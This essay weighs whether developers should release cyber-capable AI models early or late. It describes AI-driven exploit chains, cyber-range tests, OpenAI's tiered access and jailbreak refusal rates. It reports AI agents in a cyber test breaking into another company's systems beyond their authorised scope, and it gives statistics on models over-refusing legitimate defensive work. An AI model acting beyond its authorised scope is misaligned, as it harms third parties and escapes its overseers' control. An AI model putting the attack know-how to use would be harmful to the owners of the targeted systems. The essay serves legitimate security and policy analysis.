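# Whether AI developers should lead or lag in deploying frontier AI in cybersecurity

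## What cyber-capable models can do, and what it means to lead or lag

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, and by 2026 the best of them had become competent hackers. They find flaws in widely used software that are unknown to its makers, write working attacks on those flaws, and can take over a simulated company network without human guidance. Defenders want these abilities as much as attackers do, because a defender who finds a flaw first can repair it. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other companies that build such models therefore have to decide how early to release each one, to whom, and under what conditions.

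A *cyber-capable model* can find or exploit security flaws well enough to matter to attackers or defenders. A developer *leads* if it deploys such a model about as soon as it works, and *lags* if it holds the model back until stated conditions are met. Which is wiser depends a good deal on how attacks and repairs work in practice.

### From a flaw to control of a network

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone make the software do something its owner did not intend. In memory corruption, a common kind, a program writes data outside the space reserved for it, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes make the program run instructions the attacker chooses. An *exploit* is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw. Developing one takes skill, because many flaws only crash the program and the attacker must turn that crash into dependable control. A *zero-day*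 is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about, so no fix exists yet.

A single exploit is seldom enough against well-built software. Browsers run the code of web pages inside a sandbox, a walled-off process with few rights over the rest of the machine, so an attacker needs one flaw to run code in the browser and another to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's model GPT-6 Astra built such a chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened an HTML file, the exploit escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine. The model also combined several vulnerabilities on a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into root, the account with full control. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tested the model together with OpenAI, describes a partial chain. Astra found a memory-corruption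 flaw in a common browser and ran code inside the affected process, but Irregular had switched the sandbox off, and a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape it.

Attackers rarely aim to control just one machine. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report on AI as an attacker by the consultancy Booz Allen, sets out the usual sequence. The attacker scans the target and gathers information about it, gets into one machine, and secures lasting access to it. The attacker then steals credentials, gains higher privileges, and moves from machine to machine, typically ending up in control of the domain, the central system that manages who may log in to what. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) uses the older "cyber kill chain", which counts preparing the weapon as a separate step.

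Many intrusions involve no new flaw. According to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services. A model can therefore help an intruder without discovering a zero-day, by persistently trying stolen passwords and looking for insecure settings.

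### Why one skill serves both sides

Fixing a vulnerability, like exploiting one, starts with finding it. A well-meaning finder reports it privately to the software's maker, who reproduces it, writes a patch, checks that the patch breaks nothing else, and publishes the patch. Everyone who runs the software remains vulnerable until they install the patch, and its publication gives attackers a hint about where to look. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours rather than days, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Finders often withhold the details in the meantime. For example, Irregular is reporting the zero-days that Astra found to the parties concerned, but has not published the technical details because some of the flaws may still be present in running systems.

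Attackers and defenders do much the same work until the defender reports a flaw. Both study the software, guess where it will fail and build something to show that the guess was right. People in the field call this overlap *dual use*. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year contest on the defensive use of AI. *AI Cyber Challenge Winners Revealed in DARPA's $4M Cybersecurity Showdown*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports that in the August 2025 final, AI systems from seven teams found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43 of those 54. The absolute numbers are dated, but the gap between them still matters because defenders have the extra task of repairing flaws. Guo and colleagues argued the same year that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and observed that few organisations yet used it to sort and repair flaws.

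Dual use also limits how well a filter can separate attackers from defenders. A developer that blocks its model from writing exploits will block the researcher who needs one to convince a sceptical maintainer that a flaw is real. OpenAI concedes that its checks on Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security.

### Two decisions inside the word "deploy"

A developer deploys a model by releasing it for others to use. An organisation can also deploy a model as an agent in its own security, with access to its own systems. An organisation can do one without the other. A bank might use a commercially available model to search its network for weaknesses, and a developer might sell a model widely but still not trust it unsupervised on its own servers.

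*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes how engineers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, used such models to look for faulty settings in the institute's own cloud environment. The NCSC has proposed a larger effort, outlined in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, in which "red" agents would identify weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend against threats in real time. In the same article, Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that the wrong defensive action in a hospital or industrial plant can do as much damage as an attack.

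The dangers also differ, because releasing a model lets people misuse it, while using it as an agent exposes whoever runs it, and sometimes third parties, to the risk that it leaves its *authorised scope*, meaning the systems and actions that its user has permitted. OpenAI makes much the same distinction and points out that a model could act without authorisation during internal development as well as after release. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber tests broke into another company's systems.

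A developer that uses a model only in-house has still deployed it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats internal use as a deployment with its own safeguards. Before OpenAI's staff could use Astra broadly as a coding agent, the model had to pass alignment tests and a period of restricted use. Monitors watched its tool use and could page a human to stop it.

### The release options, from closed to open

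Release is a matter of degree. The options below run from the most closed to the most open.

| Option | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff and agents | All access, but not a stolen copy or harm already done outside |
| Government testers | Public bodies such as AISI | Access, but not what the testers learned |
| A few partners | Companies that the developer selects | Access, but not the flaws and exploits already found |
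| Verified tiers | Security professionals who pass checks | Access, account by account |
| General release with safeguards | Anyone with an account | Access and filter settings, but not earlier misuse |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's parameters | Nothing |

Developers have used all of these. AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Anthropic announced that model together with Project Glasswing, which ARY News calls a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival labs and other companies (*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Verified tiers, called *trusted access*, give professionals a model with fewer refusals and filters than the public gets.

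A model can be available at several levels of access at once. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but limit its use for advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then widen that access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Astra could therefore have more than one correct release date. A plan like this, in which each expansion of access depends on the results of the previous one, is called a *staged release*.

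When the general public can use a model, preventing misuse depends entirely on *safeguards*: refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, and account checks. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and account checks add further protection, and OpenAI can tighten them after launch.

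Every option except open weights gives the developer this power to adjust. While the model runs on servers the developer controls, the developer can stop a job or close an account. When OpenAI tightened its internal rules for Astra, it paused noncompliant workloads until they met the new rules. But the developer cannot recall an exploit that a user has saved, or the model itself once someone has copied its parameters. Theft is therefore a kind of involuntary open release. OpenAI now encrypts Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of the model, and restricts who can access them.

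Holding a model back also delays wider access to similar capabilities for only a limited time. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open models to become comparable to Astra in cyber skill during 2027. A developer can reverse its own release, but it can't control when someone else makes a similar capability permanently available.

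### What the models have done in tests

AISI measures cyber skill in two ways. Narrow tasks test one ability at a time, often as a "capture the flag" exercise where the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. *Cyber ranges* are simulated networks where the model must carry out a many-step attack by itself.

The best-known range is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance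 was still improving at that limit.

A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial-control range that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 deserves some caution. But the improvement came from an update to an existing model, so there was no new launch to alert people to it.

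These results appear in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also tries to measure the trend. For each narrow task, AISI estimates how long a human expert would take, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models; by February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied yearly increase from a factor of about 2.8 to about 5.9.

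Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but the suite is too limited to measure by how much. It has only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI timed people on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also capped models at 2.5 million tokens per task to keep old and new ones comparable, which understates what the new ones can do. The evidence that models are improving is strong, but the exact rate is uncertain.

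The Last Ones has a more serious weakness as a guide to real attacks. The model starts with access to a network that contains vulnerabilities for it to find. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once inside. AISI could not say whether the model could do the same to well-defended systems.

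AISI then spent five months building a harder test, "Zero Energy", which simulates a company that does sensitive research. The company has separate corporate, management and research domains, encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on its machines, and no planted route to compromise. The model starts without login credentials and has to recover the password hash of the research domain's administrator. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.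 The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for other developers' models, including Anthropic's newer Claude models.

Several features of the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, which the public versions have. A setup error let them pose as machines inside the network, so they did not have to break in from outside. One Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and no human or AI security team was monitoring the network. Haigh therefore did not treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided. *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports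 him as saying that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones.

Results on real products are more mixed. Irregular set models 226 challenges on current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest class, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's reported results on the hardened browser and operating system seem stronger, perhaps because its experts chose different targets and worked differently. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical", the top level of its risk framework, partly on that evidence. Irregular's evasion results are the most relevant to what the ranges omit. Astra scored 52% on those tasks and its predecessor 51%, so the large gains elsewhere did not extend to evading defenders who are watching.

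### Three positions on timing

People disagree about what developers should do with this evidence. Some want developers to lead by releasing models early and widely, so that as many defenders as possible can find and repair flaws before attackers have equal tools. Others would give a model to selected defenders first and widen access as flaws are repaired and safeguards are shown to work. Still others want developers to lag, waiting until they understand how people could misuse a model and how it might misbehave unprompted. No major developer holds strictly to any of these positions. OpenAI, for example, delayed parts of Astra's development and release, reserved the model's advanced security functions for a small group of testers, and within days of announcing that plan began releasing the model to the public with safeguards.

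## The case for leading with early and wide access

Supporters of early release assume that attackers will soon have equally good models, whatever any single developer does. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which opened the company's programme for verified defenders, predicts that many providers will soon offer cyber-capable models, some with open weights. If so, defenders lose time they could have spent on repairs every month that a developer holds its model back.

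Events have partly supported this argument. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber skills. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already close by early May. Attackers did not gain those skills, because Anthropic had given only about 40 organisations access and OpenAI kept strict guardrails on its public models. But anyone who had planned repairs around Anthropic's estimate had reason to doubt it.

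Attackers may not need a newer model. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) points out that a good harness, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, can improve an existing model's cyber skills by letting it compute for longer. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, treats attacks by AI agents as inevitable and criticises most AI developers for avoiding offensive skills altogether.

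An early start helps defenders most when attackers are hunting for the same flaws, as they sometimes are. Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into current products. Two days before the 2026 contest in Berlin, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six entries against Firefox then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The most likely explanation is that several contestants had been relying on that flaw.

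A short delay can still be useful. While open-weight models trail by several months, a developer can use part of that time to give selected defenders access first or to run more tests.

### What refusals cost defenders

Defenders may get little from a model released early with strict filters, because their requests can look the same as an attacker's. OpenAI's example is "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from the code's owner or from someone who wants to break in.

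OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* compares how two versions of the model respond when a user asks for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability in React Server Components, a widely used tool for building websites. Defenders want such demonstrations to check that a patch works. The ordinary version of GPT‑5.5 declines and offers a version scanner and some detection rules instead. The version for verified defenders builds a vulnerable test server, writes the exploit and documents both.

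An attacker whose request is refused can reword it or switch to an open-weight model. Security researchers have complained that even OpenAI's tier for verified defenders leaves them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which draws on TechCrunch. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that high refusal rates have troubled defenders using both OpenAI's and other developers' frontier models.

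The comparison applies only to determined attackers, though. Many attackers are not especially skilled or patient, and a refusal may stop them. The complaint is therefore a good argument for giving verified professionals a more permissive model, but a much weaker one for giving that model to everybody.

### Learning by use

OpenAI also holds that it learns most about a model by releasing it carefully and then correcting it. For example, security researchers who used GPT-5.5-Cyber told the company that it still refused too much of their work, and OpenAI trained the next version to refuse less. By June 2026 the company had also concluded that finding flaws was no longer the main difficulty, since defenders had more reports than they could handle. It therefore shifted some of its effort towards writing and testing patches.

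Users have to learn too. Fuzzing finds flaws by feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs, and designing a good fuzzing campaign normally takes an expert. *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes how engineers at the security firm used the model to set one up for zlib, a common compression library. Jared Atkinson of SpecterOps, another security company, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not managed after weeks of intermittent effort. Trail of Bits is a partner of OpenAI, and Atkinson's remark appears in OpenAI's launch announcement, so neither source is neutral.

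In all these cases, a fairly small number of experts did the learning, so the cases support early use more strongly than wide use. A developer might learn nearly as much from a few hundred varied teams as from the whole public, provided the teams include maintainers, hospitals and small firms as well as security companies.

### Who may defend themselves

OpenAI's most quoted argument is about fairness. In April 2026, a week after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed giving access to anyone who met objective criteria, checked automatically where possible, rather than choosing partners by name.

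The practical part of this argument is stronger. Much of the world's important software is maintained by people to whom no AI developer would think to offer early access. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year. An AI developer that selects large technology companies for access will protect some of this code indirectly, but those companies may never contact a lone maintainer whose code has a serious flaw.

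OpenAI makes the same case to governments in its action plan on cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, the company rejects the idea that these systems are too dangerous for wide defensive use and opposes confining them to a few approved partners.

OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) describes the cyber models as part of a push to sell to large companies, and notes that OpenAI has hired a chief revenue officer from the cybersecurity software industry. The argument can still be right, but a company that earns money from every admitted defender will tend to find reasons to admit more, so its reports of success need outside checks.

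### Open weights and older attack tools

Publishing a model's parameters is the simplest way to prevent any company from deciding who gets to defend themselves. Nobody then needs approval to use the model, and no provider can later withdraw it. Defenders can also run it privately, which matters when their code is confidential. A scan of that code produces a list of its unrepaired flaws, and few organisations want to store that list on another company's servers. OpenAI may limit use of its permissive models under zero data retention, where the provider keeps no record of a customer's requests, because it wants to see how people use them.

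The same features of open models help attackers, who can strip out the refusals and work without anyone monitoring them or closing their accounts. OpenAI treats the spread of open models as a reason to equip defenders quickly. It does not publish the weights of its own cyber models, and the argument from fairness does not require it to, because a developer can treat defenders fairly while trying to keep attackers out.

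Security professionals had a similar dispute long before AI. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned networks for known weaknesses, and critics warned that intruders would use it as readily as administrators. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore started in 2003, went further by offering a free collection of working exploits. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break in and report how they did it, now use it routinely, and criminals use it too. The position paper on teaching AI agents to hack appeals to this tradition when it says that defenders have long attacked their own systems to predict what attackers will do.

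SATAN looked for known weaknesses, and most Metasploit modules exploit flaws with published fixes, so an administrator who found a problem could usually repair it the same day. A cyber-capable model, however, can find flaws that have no fix yet. The history of these tools therefore supports giving defenders a model that demonstrates published vulnerabilities, as in the React example, more than it supports open access to a model that finds zero-days.

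### Developers as early users

AI companies need to protect their own models from theft, which gives them a reason to be among the first to use those models for defence. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes a security agent, based on GPT-5, that had been running on the company's internal code for several months before its announcement in October 2025. The agent reads a codebase and writes down what the software must protect against. It then examines each new change for flaws, tries to trigger any it suspects in an isolated environment, and attaches a proposed patch for a human to review. OpenAI says the agent found meaningful vulnerabilities in the company's own systems.

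AI could also make security policies practical when they would take people too much work. *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, an online essay from 2024, suggests having a model review every command that employees run, or carry out sensitive tasks itself so that no employee needs the access rights for them. The essay assumes that these models are trustworthy. Some readers replied that a model with such powers would become the best target for attackers, and that an intruder who subverted it could use it to hide. Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, making the models trustworthy looks like the hardest part of the proposal.

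### OpenAI's access programme

OpenAI started preparing in late 2025, when its models were improving quickly on capture-the-flag exercises. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability, one level below "Critical". The public version had refusal training and monitors that could send suspicious requests to a weaker model, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*.

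OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber at the same time to exempt defenders from some of these restrictions. Individuals verified their identity online, and companies requested access for their teams through an OpenAI representative. Researchers who wanted an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only programme. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for defensive work.

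In April OpenAI set out to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled software without its source code, as malware analysts often must. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers got this model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) announced the first participating organisations and stated the rule behind the arrangement, which is that access should widen as trust, validation and safeguards increase.

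GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI had trained it mainly to refuse fewer requests and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every test. Daniel Vaughan's *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (2026) describes the four levels of access the programme had by then: ordinary users, who needed no verification; verified individuals; approved organisations; and invited researchers, the only group that could use the new model. From June, individuals with the most permissive access also had to protect their accounts against phishing.

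OpenAI demonstrated the difference between the upper access levels by asking each model to run an exploit against a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and suggested ways for the user to check systems they owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on OpenAI's test server and returned information about the machine.

The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, released to trusted defenders in June, was also more skilled than GPT-5.5, reproducing 85.6% of the known vulnerabilities in the CyberGym test against 81.8%. OpenAI began letting security companies build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into their products, so their customers could benefit without direct access to the model. OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, in which paid researchers check the models' findings and patches before passing them to the maintainers of more than 30 open-source projects.

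In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains what each tier offers and how often its models comply with advanced requests.

| Access | What it unlocks | Checks | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol | General use, with filters that screen cyber requests | No special approval | 1.5% |
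| Daybreak Blue: GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | Finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to incidents, testing patches | Approval, identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on use, legal attestations | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red: GPT-5.6-Cyber | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit development, authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems | The same kinds of check, with a separate request for Red access | 95.0% |

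Individual members of either tier have needed a hardware security key, a physical device for logging in, since September.

The percentages come from an internal OpenAI test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. It measures how often a model responds to requests about chaining exploits, bypassing authentication, gaining higher privileges and similar tasks. OpenAI has not said how many requests the test includes or what share of them real defenders would send. Completing a request does not necessarily mean the attack would succeed.

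Even so, the results across tiers support the researchers' complaint, at least for advanced work. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves the refusals that OpenAI trained into the model, and removing the filters made almost no difference on this test. The model still refuses 98% of these requests from defenders whom OpenAI has approved for Blue. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, which is why even users with special access had objected to it.

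However, some of the refusals are easy to defend. One of OpenAI's sample requests asks for a program that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. A company testing its own laptops might need this, but so would a thief. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered the request, and both versions of GPT-5.6 Sol declined.

Making a model more permissive does not make it better at everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing them up, possibly because its reports were shorter. OpenAI recommends that most defenders start with Blue.

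### GPT-6 Cyber and its results

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers, and planned to extend it to all of Red over the following weeks. It also widened early testing of GPT-6 Astra for defensive work through Blue. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* reports that the new model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. In June OpenAI had reported 39.5% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it has since rebuilt its version of the test, so that score isn't comparable with the other two.

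The more striking results concern real software, and all the figures come from OpenAI. The company says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox. It also says the model produced working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Each exploit gives an ordinary user root access, but the attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine.

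Help Net Security's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that one group of AI agents picked out the parts of the kernel that matter for security and that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group searched those parts and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each flaw on isolated virtual machines and succeeded with 1,724. Attacks on machines with the standard protections switched on then yielded 1,169 root exploits, or 948 after OpenAI grouped those that relied on the same flaw. The run cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per vulnerability.

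Human review was necessary. In an early run, the agents reported 200 successful exploits, but 20 of those exploits reached root through a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to use. OpenAI added an independent check for this, and its researchers now review every exploit and patch before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

The figure of 588 new flaws may also indicate how much time defenders have. The other 360 flaws exactly equal the sum of the 61 that developers had already patched in the main kernel and the 299 under public discussion when OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis. If OpenAI counted this way, other people had independently found more than a third of the same flaws, which strongly supports the claim that holding a model back does not keep vulnerabilities secret.

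It is less clear how many of the flaws have been repaired. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, writes that the software's owners had patched all of them. That is hard to reconcile with the Linux figures, since OpenAI was still working through its reports in order of severity, or with Hardwareluxx's count of just over 60 Firefox fixes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* says the Linux report reads like guerrilla marketing, though it does not dismiss the findings. A few days later, Linux creator Linus Torvalds was cautiously hopeful, writing that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, "and that sounds lovely if true" (ITPro, *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*).

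### Cheating, theft and OpenAI's own restrictions

Wide access through verification depends on the verification working. An attacker could use false papers, set up a front company, or take over a real researcher's account. Hardware keys make account takeovers much harder. The other methods are harder to prevent, because an identity check establishes who someone is, not what they intend. OpenAI's live-target request included no proof that the user had any right to attack the server.

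OpenAI therefore relies on watching what approved users do, and has added monitoring and further checks on risky requests for GPT-6 Cyber. A programme that depends on monitoring can quickly lose the goodwill of honest users. In autumn 2026 the company told members of Daybreak Blue with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had opted out. Many feared they would be training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that members could still opt out of training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

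Supporters of early access can reply that someone who gets into a restricted model by cheating gains only the capabilities that freely available models lack, and leaves a record while using it. That is a fair answer when the model is only slightly ahead of open ones, but even a brief period of undetected access to a model that can produce hundreds of root exploits could do lasting damage.

Theft of the model is a separate danger. Admitting more customers does not by itself give them copies, because they use the model on servers that OpenAI controls and never receive its parameters. A permissive model would save a thief the work of removing refusals, but a thief who stole an ordinary model could train them away. The extra risk from the permissive version was therefore modest for the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was hardly more capable than its parent. It is larger for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI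 says outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra does not refuse. Any archive of working exploits for unpatched software also needs protection, because a thief could use it without the model.

The most awkward objection for OpenAI is that it restricts access itself. In April it rejected central decisions about who may defend themselves, but in the same announcement it reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users. Each later cyber model has also begun with a limited group. OpenAI writes the criteria, judges the applications and chooses who gets access first. In April it spoke of admitting thousands of individual defenders, and in November it again put membership in the "thousands". That is far more than Glasswing's initial 40 organisations, but a small part of the security profession.

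Criteria that anyone can try to meet give small teams a chance at access when a list of invited partners would miss them. But the difference between the two approaches is greatest at the lower levels of access. OpenAI offers its general models and Daybreak Blue early and widely, much as its argument recommends, while it too starts with selected defenders for its strongest cyber models.

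## The case for giving selected defenders access first

Staged release of AI models goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fluent text. The company at first published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It then released larger versions and published the full model that November, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

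Giving selected defenders access to cyber-capable models before everyone else is a middle course between leading and lagging. The best argument for it is that a few organisations can deliver most of the benefit, while every new user adds risk. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw in its operating system, more than a billion devices can receive the fix. The ten-thousandth organisation to get the model will probably protect only itself, but an intruder who takes over its account gains as much access to the model as one who takes over Apple's. Starting with the most important defenders therefore brings much of the benefit early while risk grows slowly.

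### Differential access

In 2025 researchers turned this argument into a strategy for developers called *differential access*: shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. They described three versions, from least to most restrictive.

*Promote Access* suits models that add little to what attackers already have. The developer releases such a model openly, perhaps with its weights, and encourages particular defenders to use it through discounts, training or early access. *Manage Access* suits riskier models. The public gets a version that refuses dual-use requests, while verified users get more access, in tiers that depend on how well they protect their own systems and how many people rely on them. *Deny by Default* is for models that could give a criminal gang the abilities of a state, or find and exploit flaws so fast that private reporting and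 patching cannot keep up. Only a few defenders may use these models or, in the extreme case, only the developer and governments.

Deny by Default still gives some defenders access, on the grounds that excluding all of them would also be dangerous. Attackers can use an open model slightly behind the frontier, steal a closed one, or build their own. If no defender has had a comparable model in the meantime, attackers will find software that nobody has checked with one. The paper calls this gap an *offensive overhang*. It matters less when a developer is years ahead and guards its model well. But open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cyber skill, so an overhang could form within a year.

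### Choosing the defenders

The researchers grade defenders on *maturity* and *criticality*. Maturity is how secure an organisation already is and how readily it can use AI tools. Criticality is how much damage its failure would cause, either to other people's software and security or to services such as power and water.

Defenders who score high on both are "keystone defenders", such as the makers of operating systems, the large cloud providers and the main security companies. They get access first, together with "low-maturity critical actors". A typical low-maturity actor is an electricity company with decades-old control equipment, no AI specialists, and strict rules about changing anything. "Force multipliers", including independent researchers and bug-bounty hunters, come next. They are skilled and can help many others, but they are numerous and hard to oversee, so the researchers expect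 them to be among the first to lose access if a model's skill or misuse rises sharply.

Any defender who gets an advanced model should also meet minimum standards of security, legal compliance and monitoring. But an electricity company may need help precisely because it would fail to meet them. The researchers propose helping such a company through the firms that supply its equipment and monitor its networks.

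The electricity company may not need the strongest model. The researchers reviewed five attacks or campaigns against critical infrastructure and judged that faulty settings mattered more than software flaws in all of them. In the Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, for example, the intruders used a remote-access account that had no second login check. A modest model that finds such mistakes could help a utility more than a stronger model that excels at finding zero-days.

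### One model through the procedure

The table applies the procedure's six steps to Claude Mythos Preview as it stood in April 2026, using what Anthropic and AISI had published about the model.

| Step | What the developer does | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assess the model | Rates its cyber skills from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state) and uses the highest rating in any area | Probably 4 (human expert) or above, since it found serious flaws in every major operating system and browser |
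| 2. Set a goal | Picks a specific problem that defenders could solve with the model | Repair the most widely used software before other developers' models catch up |
| 3. Select defenders | Grades candidates by maturity and criticality | Makers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and security tools |
| 4. Settle the approach | Picks one of the three approaches, or mixes them | Deny by Default at first, then Manage Access as safeguards improve |
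| 5. Plan the support | Arranges funding, training, computing capacity and partners | Free use for poorer projects, and help with checking and patching |
| 6. Build the controls | Sets up identity checks, limits on the model and monitoring | Verified accounts, strong logins and records of use |

Step 1 requires more judgement than the scale suggests. AISI had shown that the model could take over a simulated network but not that it could evade active defenders, so one assessor might rate it 4 and another 5. The goal in step 2 affects the result at least as much. If Anthropic had set out to protect hospitals instead of common software, step 3 would have produced a quite different list.

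The researchers also sketched four schemes to show what the procedure might lead to:

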